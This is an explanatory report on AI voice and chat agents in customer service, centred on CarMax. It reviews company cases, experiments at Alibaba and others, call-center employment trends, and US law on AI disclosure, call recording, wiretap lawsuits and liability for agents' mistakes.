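Independent figures on voice agents at car dealers are hard to find. The nearest evidence, which isn't independent, comes from Centerfield, a company that handles sales calls about car insurance. It compared AI-handled and human-handled calls among 72,767 received between May 22 and June 22, 2026, and reported that the AI matched human quality at lower cost. One of its two quality measures was the transfer rate, but an AI agent can transfer the same share of callers as a person and still transfer the wrong ones. The AI may also have had easier calls, unless Centerfield assigned them at random.

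### Commonwealth Bank and the 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its union that it would cut 90 jobs. The bank tied 45 of them to a new AI voice bot on its inbound customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Employees, however, said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. Because the bank wouldn't share its call figures, the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

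In August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the jobs. The affected employees could stay or take a voluntary buyout.

The 2,000 calls a week that the bank said its bot handled seem too few to justify cutting 45 jobs. If each call would have taken an employee ten minutes, the bot saved about 333 hours a week, or the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. To replace 45 people, the calls would have had to average 51 minutes. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, but in that case it was cutting the jobs before the bot had taken over enough of the work.

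The bank and the union could also both have been right about the calls. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made 5,000 more for other reasons, employees would have had 3,000 more to answer. CarMax could have the same problem, because rising sales probably bring more calls.

The bank reversed the job cuts, but accounts of the reversal don't describe it switching off the bot. It is unclear whether the bot has since reduced the employees' workload.

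### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, made much larger claims. In December 2023, it stopped hiring anyone except engineers. By May 2024, its chatbot, built on OpenAI's models, was helping with two-thirds of customer service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to profit that year.

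In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality," according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. He now wanted customers to know they could always reach a human. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot in which people answer customer inquiries from home, choosing when to work as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace Klarna's "few thousand" outsourced human agents.

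Many headlines treated this as the failure of Klarna's AI project. Siemiatkowski disputed that, and OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports that he said Klarna was giving AI more customer service work.

Klarna may have needed both the chatbot and its human agents because the requests that reached people took more work. Suppose "a few thousand" means 2,000 people. If the chatbot handled two-thirds of requests and replaced 700 agents, while those 2,000 people handled the other third, the average request that reached a person took almost six times as much work as one the chatbot handled. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different years and some of the contractors may have worked part-time. But it is consistent with the chatbot taking mostly short questions, as CarMax's voice agents probably do.

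By February 2026 Siemiatkowski was saying that nobody at Klarna had lost a job to the assistant. According to CX Foundation (2026), the company had used fewer contractors and hadn't replaced people who left. His statement is hard to reconcile with the tone of Klarna's earlier claims, although a company can shrink a great deal without layoffs, and the contractors who lost the work weren't Klarna employees.

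Klarna now has AI answer the easy questions and promotes human help as a "VIP experience," CX Dive reports. It recruits some of its human agents from its own customers. Siemiatkowski still plans to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long term, so Klarna has mainly changed who gets to speak to a person and has cut back little on automation.

### An experiment with AI answering first

An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, isolates the effect of the AI much better than executives' accounts, which can't separate it from everything else that changed. The setup resembles CarMax's in that an AI agent answered first and a person took over when it had trouble, but Alibaba's customers typed instead of calling.

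Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent. The agent handled only standardized problems, about 6% of all chats, and these workers answered the rest themselves. The other 345 workers answered all of their chats themselves.

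On the standardized problems, the agent shortened chats by 16.8% on average. Customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within seven days, but they rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

The researchers then divided the agent's 11,069 chats by how they went, and compared each group with similar chats that workers had handled alone.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
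|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished it alone | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Software flagged a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 9% | 41% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

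When the agent finished a chat alone, the customer was no more likely to come back but was noticeably less satisfied. A company that counts a chat as resolved if the customer doesn't return would miss this drop in satisfaction, which is a good reason for CarMax to ask callers for a rating as well.

The comparison for unhappy customers is less reliable. Software sorted those chats after they had started to go badly, and the researchers couldn't identify which customers in the other group would have become equally annoyed. Some of the 0.93-point drop probably comes from comparing angry customers with a more ordinary mix. The result for chats the agent finished alone is more striking for the same reason, because those chats were presumably among the easiest.

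Workers who took over from the agent after a customer became frustrated also put in less effort. They replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. The researchers suggest that by then the workers saw the chat as a lost cause. If CarMax's associates react similarly, transferring callers too late could also worsen the help they get from associates.

At Alibaba, the workers' other customers benefited slightly. Their chats, which the AI never touched, became 1.8% shorter and got ratings 0.09 points higher, apparently because workers with less to handle at once paid more attention to them. CarMax promised this kind of benefit when it said the voice agents would free associates for bigger decisions.

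CarMax's callers could be happier with AI than Alibaba's customers were. Alibaba's experiment compared AI with a human worker, while many CarMax callers would otherwise have reached a phone menu and perhaps waited in a queue. Alibaba's agent also ran on 2024 technology. But Alibaba's workers could watch a chat and step in early, which is difficult on a phone call unless somebody is listening.

### AI that helps the staff

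AI has had better results with customers when it advises the person talking to them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 support agents for a large American business software company. The company gave them an assistant that suggested replies in text chats, and the agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. Because the company introduced the assistant gradually, the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

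On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents resolved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with over six months' experience. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. Customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often.

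Alibaba tested a similar assistant with randomly chosen workers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the assistant made chats faster and raised customers' ratings on average, but did not significantly affect whether customers returned with the same issue. Ratings fell for the best workers, who spent more time away from each chat when they used the assistant.

At the same company, ratings went up when AI helped a person write the replies and went down when AI wrote to the customer itself. Neither use of AI clearly changed how many customers had to come back. The two experiments covered different kinds of chat, so they can't show exactly how much a human adds, but they suggest that customers value something in the conversation besides getting an answer.

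These studies apply more to CarMax's earlier tools, such as Cresta and Rhodes, than to its voice agents. They could still matter for the calls that the voice agents transfer to associates. As the voice agents answer the simple questions, new associates will have fewer easy calls to learn on, and an AI assistant that speeds up their training would be more valuable.

### AI on the phone

There is less evidence from actual voice conversations. The largest experiment was on job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

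Job offers went to 9.73% of the applicants the AI interviewed, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, a 12% increase, or about one extra offer per 100 applicants. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still working a month later. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), an updated version of the study, found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

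The AI seems to have done well partly because it asked its questions consistently. It covered more topics than the recruiters and drew out more information useful for hiring. Applicants rated both kinds of interview similarly overall, though they found the AI less natural.

The voice agent had technical problems in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

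CarMax's agents have a harder job in some ways. An AI interviewer asks questions set in advance, while a CarMax caller can ask about anything and may need an answer from a live inventory. Applicants also tolerate a lot because they want the job, but a shopper can call another dealer. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company, which benefits from the result, but only after the study was finished.

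AI callers did much worse than human callers at persuading people to pay their debts. *Better than Human?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied a Chinese consumer lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day past due, the AI callers had collected less than the human callers, and the gap equaled 12% of the outstanding balance. Human callers then took over the AI's cases, and most of the gap closed within days, but about one percentage point remained a year later.

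That AI dates from 2021 and chose its replies from templates, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about agents built on large language models. The borrowers also hadn't asked anyone to call them. The lasting effect of a poor first contact could still apply to CarMax. If a caller has a bad experience with its AI agent, a good salesperson may not be able to undo all of the damage afterward.

CarMax has so far not used its voice agents to persuade customers. The debt experiment gives it some reason to be careful about starting, though a test with a current model could well produce a different result.

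Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered an experiment on a task closer to CarMax's plans, in which an AI agent books appointments by phone for a large technology company. Some people hear an extra sentence explaining why the company is using AI, to test whether this improves the call. CarMax could run the same test by changing one line of its agent's greeting.

### What callers say and what they do

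In a survey of 1,000 North American consumers in early 2026, 59.1% said they would give an AI voice agent time to solve their problem if they knew they could reach a person. Another 30% said they would ask for a person immediately, and 11% said they would hang up. The research firm Metrigy ran the survey, but the figures come from an article by Oriserve, a company with an interest in the subject. The article's title, *59% of Consumers Will Trust an AI Voice Agent*, overstates the result, because people who will let an agent try don't necessarily trust it.

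People's actual choices look more favorable to AI. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of applicants given a choice picked the AI interviewer. Only 5% of applicants ended an interview because they objected to talking to an AI, less than half the share of consumers who said they would hang up.

The applicants differ too much from CarMax's callers for a direct comparison. They were in the Philippines and generally had a positive view of AI. Those who chose the AI also had lower test scores on average, so some may have been avoiding a human judge. Americans calling about a used car don't have that reason to prefer AI.

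People often answer surveys about AI phone agents with the worst phone system they have used in mind. They may behave differently when the agent answers at once and understands them. But staying on the line doesn't necessarily mean they are satisfied. At Alibaba, customers accepted the AI's help and then gave it lower ratings.

CarMax can measure all of this in its own calls. If 11% of callers really did hang up on hearing an AI, most would do so in the first few seconds. Some companies leave those calls out of their resolution rates, so CarMax would need to count them separately. It could also track how many callers ask for a person before saying what they want, and whether that share falls as regular customers get used to the agent.

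### Call-center jobs

Call-center employment has started to fall worldwide. In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio's figures cover 70 quarters, going back to 2009, and employment was lower than a year earlier only in the most recent eight.

That is a slow decline compared with CarMax's cut of about 30% in its own centers. It began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which doesn't prove that the chatbots caused it. But in middle-income countries, call-center employment used to rise and fall with other office work. Since ChatGPT launched, it has stalled or fallen while other office work kept growing, so a general economic slowdown isn't a good explanation. Better websites and apps could still account for part of the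 decline.

Most workers who leave don't move up. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher.

Outsourced customer service is still growing in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centers worldwide. The country's contact-center association counted 1.68 million full-time employees, up 4%, according to Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*. That is about 65,000 more people. The wider outsourcing industry had about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

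Call center jobs can increase in the Philippines while decreasing worldwide. If an American company closes a call center with 1,000 employees and hires 600 people in Manila, there are 400 fewer jobs overall, even though the Philippines has gained 600. AI could encourage such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when technology makes language less of a barrier.

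The Philippine figures also cover more than telephone work, and they come from an association that promotes the industry. Growth there may not last, either. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that export revenue is still rising but employment growth is slowing, as one would expect if software were helping each worker handle more customers.

In the United States, AI seems to have reduced employment among younger workers first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to study occupations exposed to AI, including customer service. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work instead of helping someone do it.

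At CarMax, the call-center assistant's job is the most like these. The voice agents already answer some of the questions that assistants would otherwise take, and they may soon handle appointments too. This version of the software is less of a threat to consultants' jobs, but CarMax may find it harder to recruit consultants if fewer people start out as assistants.

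## What US law requires when an AI answers a customer's call

Congress has passed no general law on AI voice agents, so a caller's rights depend mostly on state law and on older rules about wiretapping and deception. CarMax sells cars in 41 states, and shoppers can call from anywhere, so a greeting that meets the legal requirements in one caller's state may not meet them in another's.

### Must the agent say that it is an AI?

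The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a company to disclose its use of AI when a customer makes a "clear and unambiguous" request to know. "Am I talking to a robot?" would count, but "Who is this?" probably wouldn't. The law covers both audio and text systems that give unscripted replies, so it would apply to an agent built on a large language model but not to a recorded phone menu.

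A violation can cost up to $2,500. The state can't penalize the company under this rule if the agent clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout. One sentence in the greeting may not be enough on a long call, so CarMax could have the agent repeat it before booking an appointment.

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires clear notice, even if the caller doesn't ask, whenever a chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. The definition of a chatbot includes "aural" communication, so the law covers phone calls. CarMax might not need to give notice if its agent has a stilted, synthetic voice, but the more natural the agent sounds, the more likely CarMax is to need to.

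California's bot law, which took effect in 2019, is narrower. As enacted, it covers automated accounts on websites and apps, so it could apply to a chat with Skye on CarMax's website but not to a phone call. Even online, it applies only when someone hides that an account is a bot in order to deceive people about what it tells them, and does so to make a sale or influence a vote.

The simplest policy for CarMax would be to tell every caller at the start that an AI is answering. CarMax might lose some callers, since 11% of the consumers in Metrigy's survey said they would hang up on an AI, but the disclosure would help it show that callers had agreed to be recorded.

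### Is there a right to reach a person?

Federal law gives customers no general right to reach a person when they call a retailer. CarMax decides what happens when a caller asks for a person.

The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* would change that. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It hasn't become law. An official of the Communications Workers of America was still campaigning for it in the fall of 2026, according to *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep* from America's Work Force Union Podcast. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

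Under the bill, a company that uses AI for customer service would have to say so at the start of each call. It would also have to tell callers that they could ask for a person located in the United States, if possible by saying a word such as "agent." If they asked, the company would have to transfer them "immediately." Each year it would have to certify to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whether it had complied. These duties would begin a year after the bill became law.

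An immediate transfer could be difficult for CarMax because its voice agent answers calls at hours when its associates aren't working. The bill makes no exception for these calls, so unless the FTC's regulations allowed a delay, CarMax might have to either staff its lines or switch the agent off overnight. It is also unclear whether putting the caller in a queue would count as an immediate transfer.

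The bill also might not cover every caller. It defines a consumer as someone who "purchases, transacts, or contracts" for goods or services, which may leave out someone who calls only to ask whether a car is on the lot.

Much of the rest of the bill concerns moving call centers abroad. Companies that did so could lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans for up to five years, but the penalty would not apply to replacing employees with software.

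*Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), a proposal by the Federal Communications Commission, would also let callers ask for a transfer to a US call center, where they couldn't be made to wait longer than callers sent there initially. But it wouldn't help someone calling CarMax, because it covers phone, cable and satellite companies and addresses where the call center is, not whether a person answers. Comments closed in June 2026, and the commission appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

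### When the agent makes the call

Federal law is much stricter about artificial voices on calls a company makes than on calls it receives. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally prohibits calling people with an artificial voice without their prior consent, and in February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. When a customer calls a CarMax store, the customer makes the call, so CarMax doesn't need this consent to answer with an AI voice.

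The FCC points out that an inbound call becomes an outbound one when the caller accepts a callback. The limits on artificial voices don't apply if an associate makes that call and does the talking, but they would apply if CarMax's AI agent returned the call or phoned a customer to confirm a test drive.

A customer who asks for a callback has probably consented to it, but FCC rules generally require written consent for sales calls that use an artificial voice. Agreeing to a reminder about one test drive wouldn't let the agent call two weeks later about another car. A customer can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law willfully or knowingly.

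### May an outside vendor record and analyze the call?

Federal law usually lets a company record its own calls, because only one party has to consent and the company is a party. California and about a dozen other states generally require everyone's consent. CarMax can't avoid California's rule by recording the calls in Virginia, because California's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the state's law protected clients in California whose calls a brokerage had recorded in Georgia.

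Section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits recording a confidential conversation without consent. Section 631 prohibits an outsider from tapping a call, or learning its contents while it is in progress, without consent. Callers can consent by staying on the line after a clear notice. CarMax is a party to its own calls, so a lawsuit under section 631 depends on whether the AI vendor is an outsider.

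Two older California cases show the difference. In one, a man taped his own phone call, which was legal under section 631 because he was part of the conversation. In the other, a woman had someone secretly listen to her call with her ex-husband, who was allowed to sue the listener.

Courts disagree about whether an AI vendor is more like the tape recorder or the secret listener. Under the "extension" test, a vendor that only handles data for its client is like the tape recorder. Under the "capability" test, a vendor is like the secret listener if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it doesn't.

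Judges who prefer the capability test point out that section 631 separately prohibits using what an eavesdropper learns, and that this ban would add very little if a vendor counted as an outsider only when it used the data. A weakness of the test is that almost any company that stores recordings could find another use for them.

*Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, concerns Google's AI software for other companies' call centers. Misael Ambriz first sued over a call to Verizon, and the judge dismissed the complaint but let him revise it. The later version also involved calls to Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot. According to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws*, the callers spoke with a virtual agent and then with a person, without knowing that Google was listening and transcribing.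 Google argued that it only supplied a tool.

On February 10, 2025, the judge let the revised case continue. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warns software companies that their ability to use the calls, even if they never do, may be enough for a lawsuit to survive at this stage.

The facts in the same court's *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025) are closer to CarMax's. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's and took her order, address and credit card number. She said she didn't know the voice belonged to ConverseNow, whose AI answers calls for more than a thousand restaurants. ConverseNow's website advertised that its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of conversations a month.

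ConverseNow argued that it was an extension of Domino's, and that it was a party to the call because its own software had answered. Judge Susan Illston rejected both arguments. She adopted the capability test and noted that Taylor had called Domino's and thought she was talking to Domino's. A vendor therefore can't count on avoiding section 631 just because its agent answers first.

ConverseNow also argued that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms." Illston found that Taylor's personal and payment details were enough for a claim under section 632. She said an earlier case about a Home Depot chat was different because the customer had discussed products and orders but no financial information. A call to CarMax about whether a CR-V is on the lot is more like the Home Depot chat, while a call about a loan is more like Taylor's. But another section of the act covers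 calls involving cell phones even if they aren't confidential.

Illston let the case continue in August 2025. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume the allegations are true, so her ruling didn't decide whether ConverseNow had broken the law. ConverseNow agreed to settle in June 2026, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026), so the court probably won't decide that question.

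Later rulings have been mixed. According to Farley and Saladrigas's *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (2026), another federal court in California applied the capability test in November 2025 to Invoca, whose software analyzes customer calls. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that a federal judge let eavesdropping claims proceed against the transcription company Otter.ai in August 2026.

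A San Francisco court, however, rejected a lawsuit against Dialpad, which uses AI to transcribe calls. The court ruled that Dialpad was exempt as a telephone service provider whose AI was part of its service, according to Keker, Van Nest & Peters, the law firm that represented Dialpad (*S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law*, 2025). In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a federal wiretap claim against RingCentral for a similar reason, Farley and Saladrigas report. Sierra might find this defense harder to use because its main product is the AI agent, not the phone service.

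Plaintiffs also need evidence that a vendor intercepted their words. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against a woman who used the shoe company Converse's website chat. Her evidence showed at most that Converse's vendor could read her messages, not that it had read them in transit, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Interception may be easier to prove against the vendor of a voice agent, because the software has to process the caller's words during the conversation to reply.

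To sue in federal court, plaintiffs must also show that they have suffered a real injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, a law journal article, predicts that AI vendors will use a recent ruling for Microsoft to argue that being able to misuse a call does not by itself injure anyone. Plaintiffs who lose on this point might still be able to sue in state court.

None of these cases involves CarMax or Sierra. If a caller in California sued over a CarMax call, the court would probably look at what Sierra can do with the recording. Sierra has described studying its call data to improve how its agents handle interruptions, but it has not said whether that data included CarMax's calls. A contract that forbids Sierra to reuse the calls would help the defense under the extension test, but it might not be enough under the capability test if the judge considered what Sierra was technically able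 to do.

Damages are at least $5,000 per violation, and the company that hires the vendor may also be liable, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025). If each of CarMax's 34 California stores took ten calls a day, and a court found a violation in every call, the damages for one day would be at least $1.7 million. A vendor may therefore prefer to settle even a case it expects to win.

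Farley and Saladrigas warn that the usual notice, "this call may be recorded," may not be enough if another company is also analyzing the call as it happens. CarMax's agent could tell callers, "I'm an AI assistant. CarMax and its service provider Sierra record and analyze this call." Anyone who heard that and kept talking would have a weak claim.

### Who answers for a wrong price or appointment?

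CarMax would generally be responsible for what its agent tells customers. Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of responsibility in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian small-claims case. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about discounts for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after the trip.

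The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and pointed out that it had linked to the correct policy. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. US courts don't have to follow the decision, but they would probably find the separate-entity argument just as weak.

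The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their decision, such as the price. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The FTC also wrote a rule for car dealers, but a federal appeals court threw it out in January 2025, so the general prohibition applies.

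Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but many state consumer-protection laws let them sue. Under the Utah Code, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection laws can't defend itself by arguing that AI made the statement at issue.

Suppose CarMax's agent tells a man that a CR-V costs $21,998 when the posted price is $23,998, and he drives 100 miles to buy it. He might be able to recover the cost of the trip, depending on his state's law and on whether he should have checked the price online. He probably couldn't make CarMax sell him the car at the lower price, because almost every state requires a signed record for a sale of goods worth $500 or more. The FTC is unlikely to pursue one misheard or misspoken number. An agent that regularly left mandatory fees out of its prices would be a more serious problem, especially now that the FTC is enforcing its guidelines on dealers'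 advertised prices.

Customers usually lose even less from a mistaken appointment. If the agent confirms a test drive without recording it, the customer loses some time and fuel, which is rarely worth a lawsuit. CarMax may lose the sale, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent such mistakes. It might recover some of its losses from Sierra, depending on their contract.

With a recording, such disputes would be easier to settle than disputes over what a salesperson promised. The audio would be better evidence than the agent's log, which might include the full text of a warning even if the customer interrupted and didn't hear all of it.
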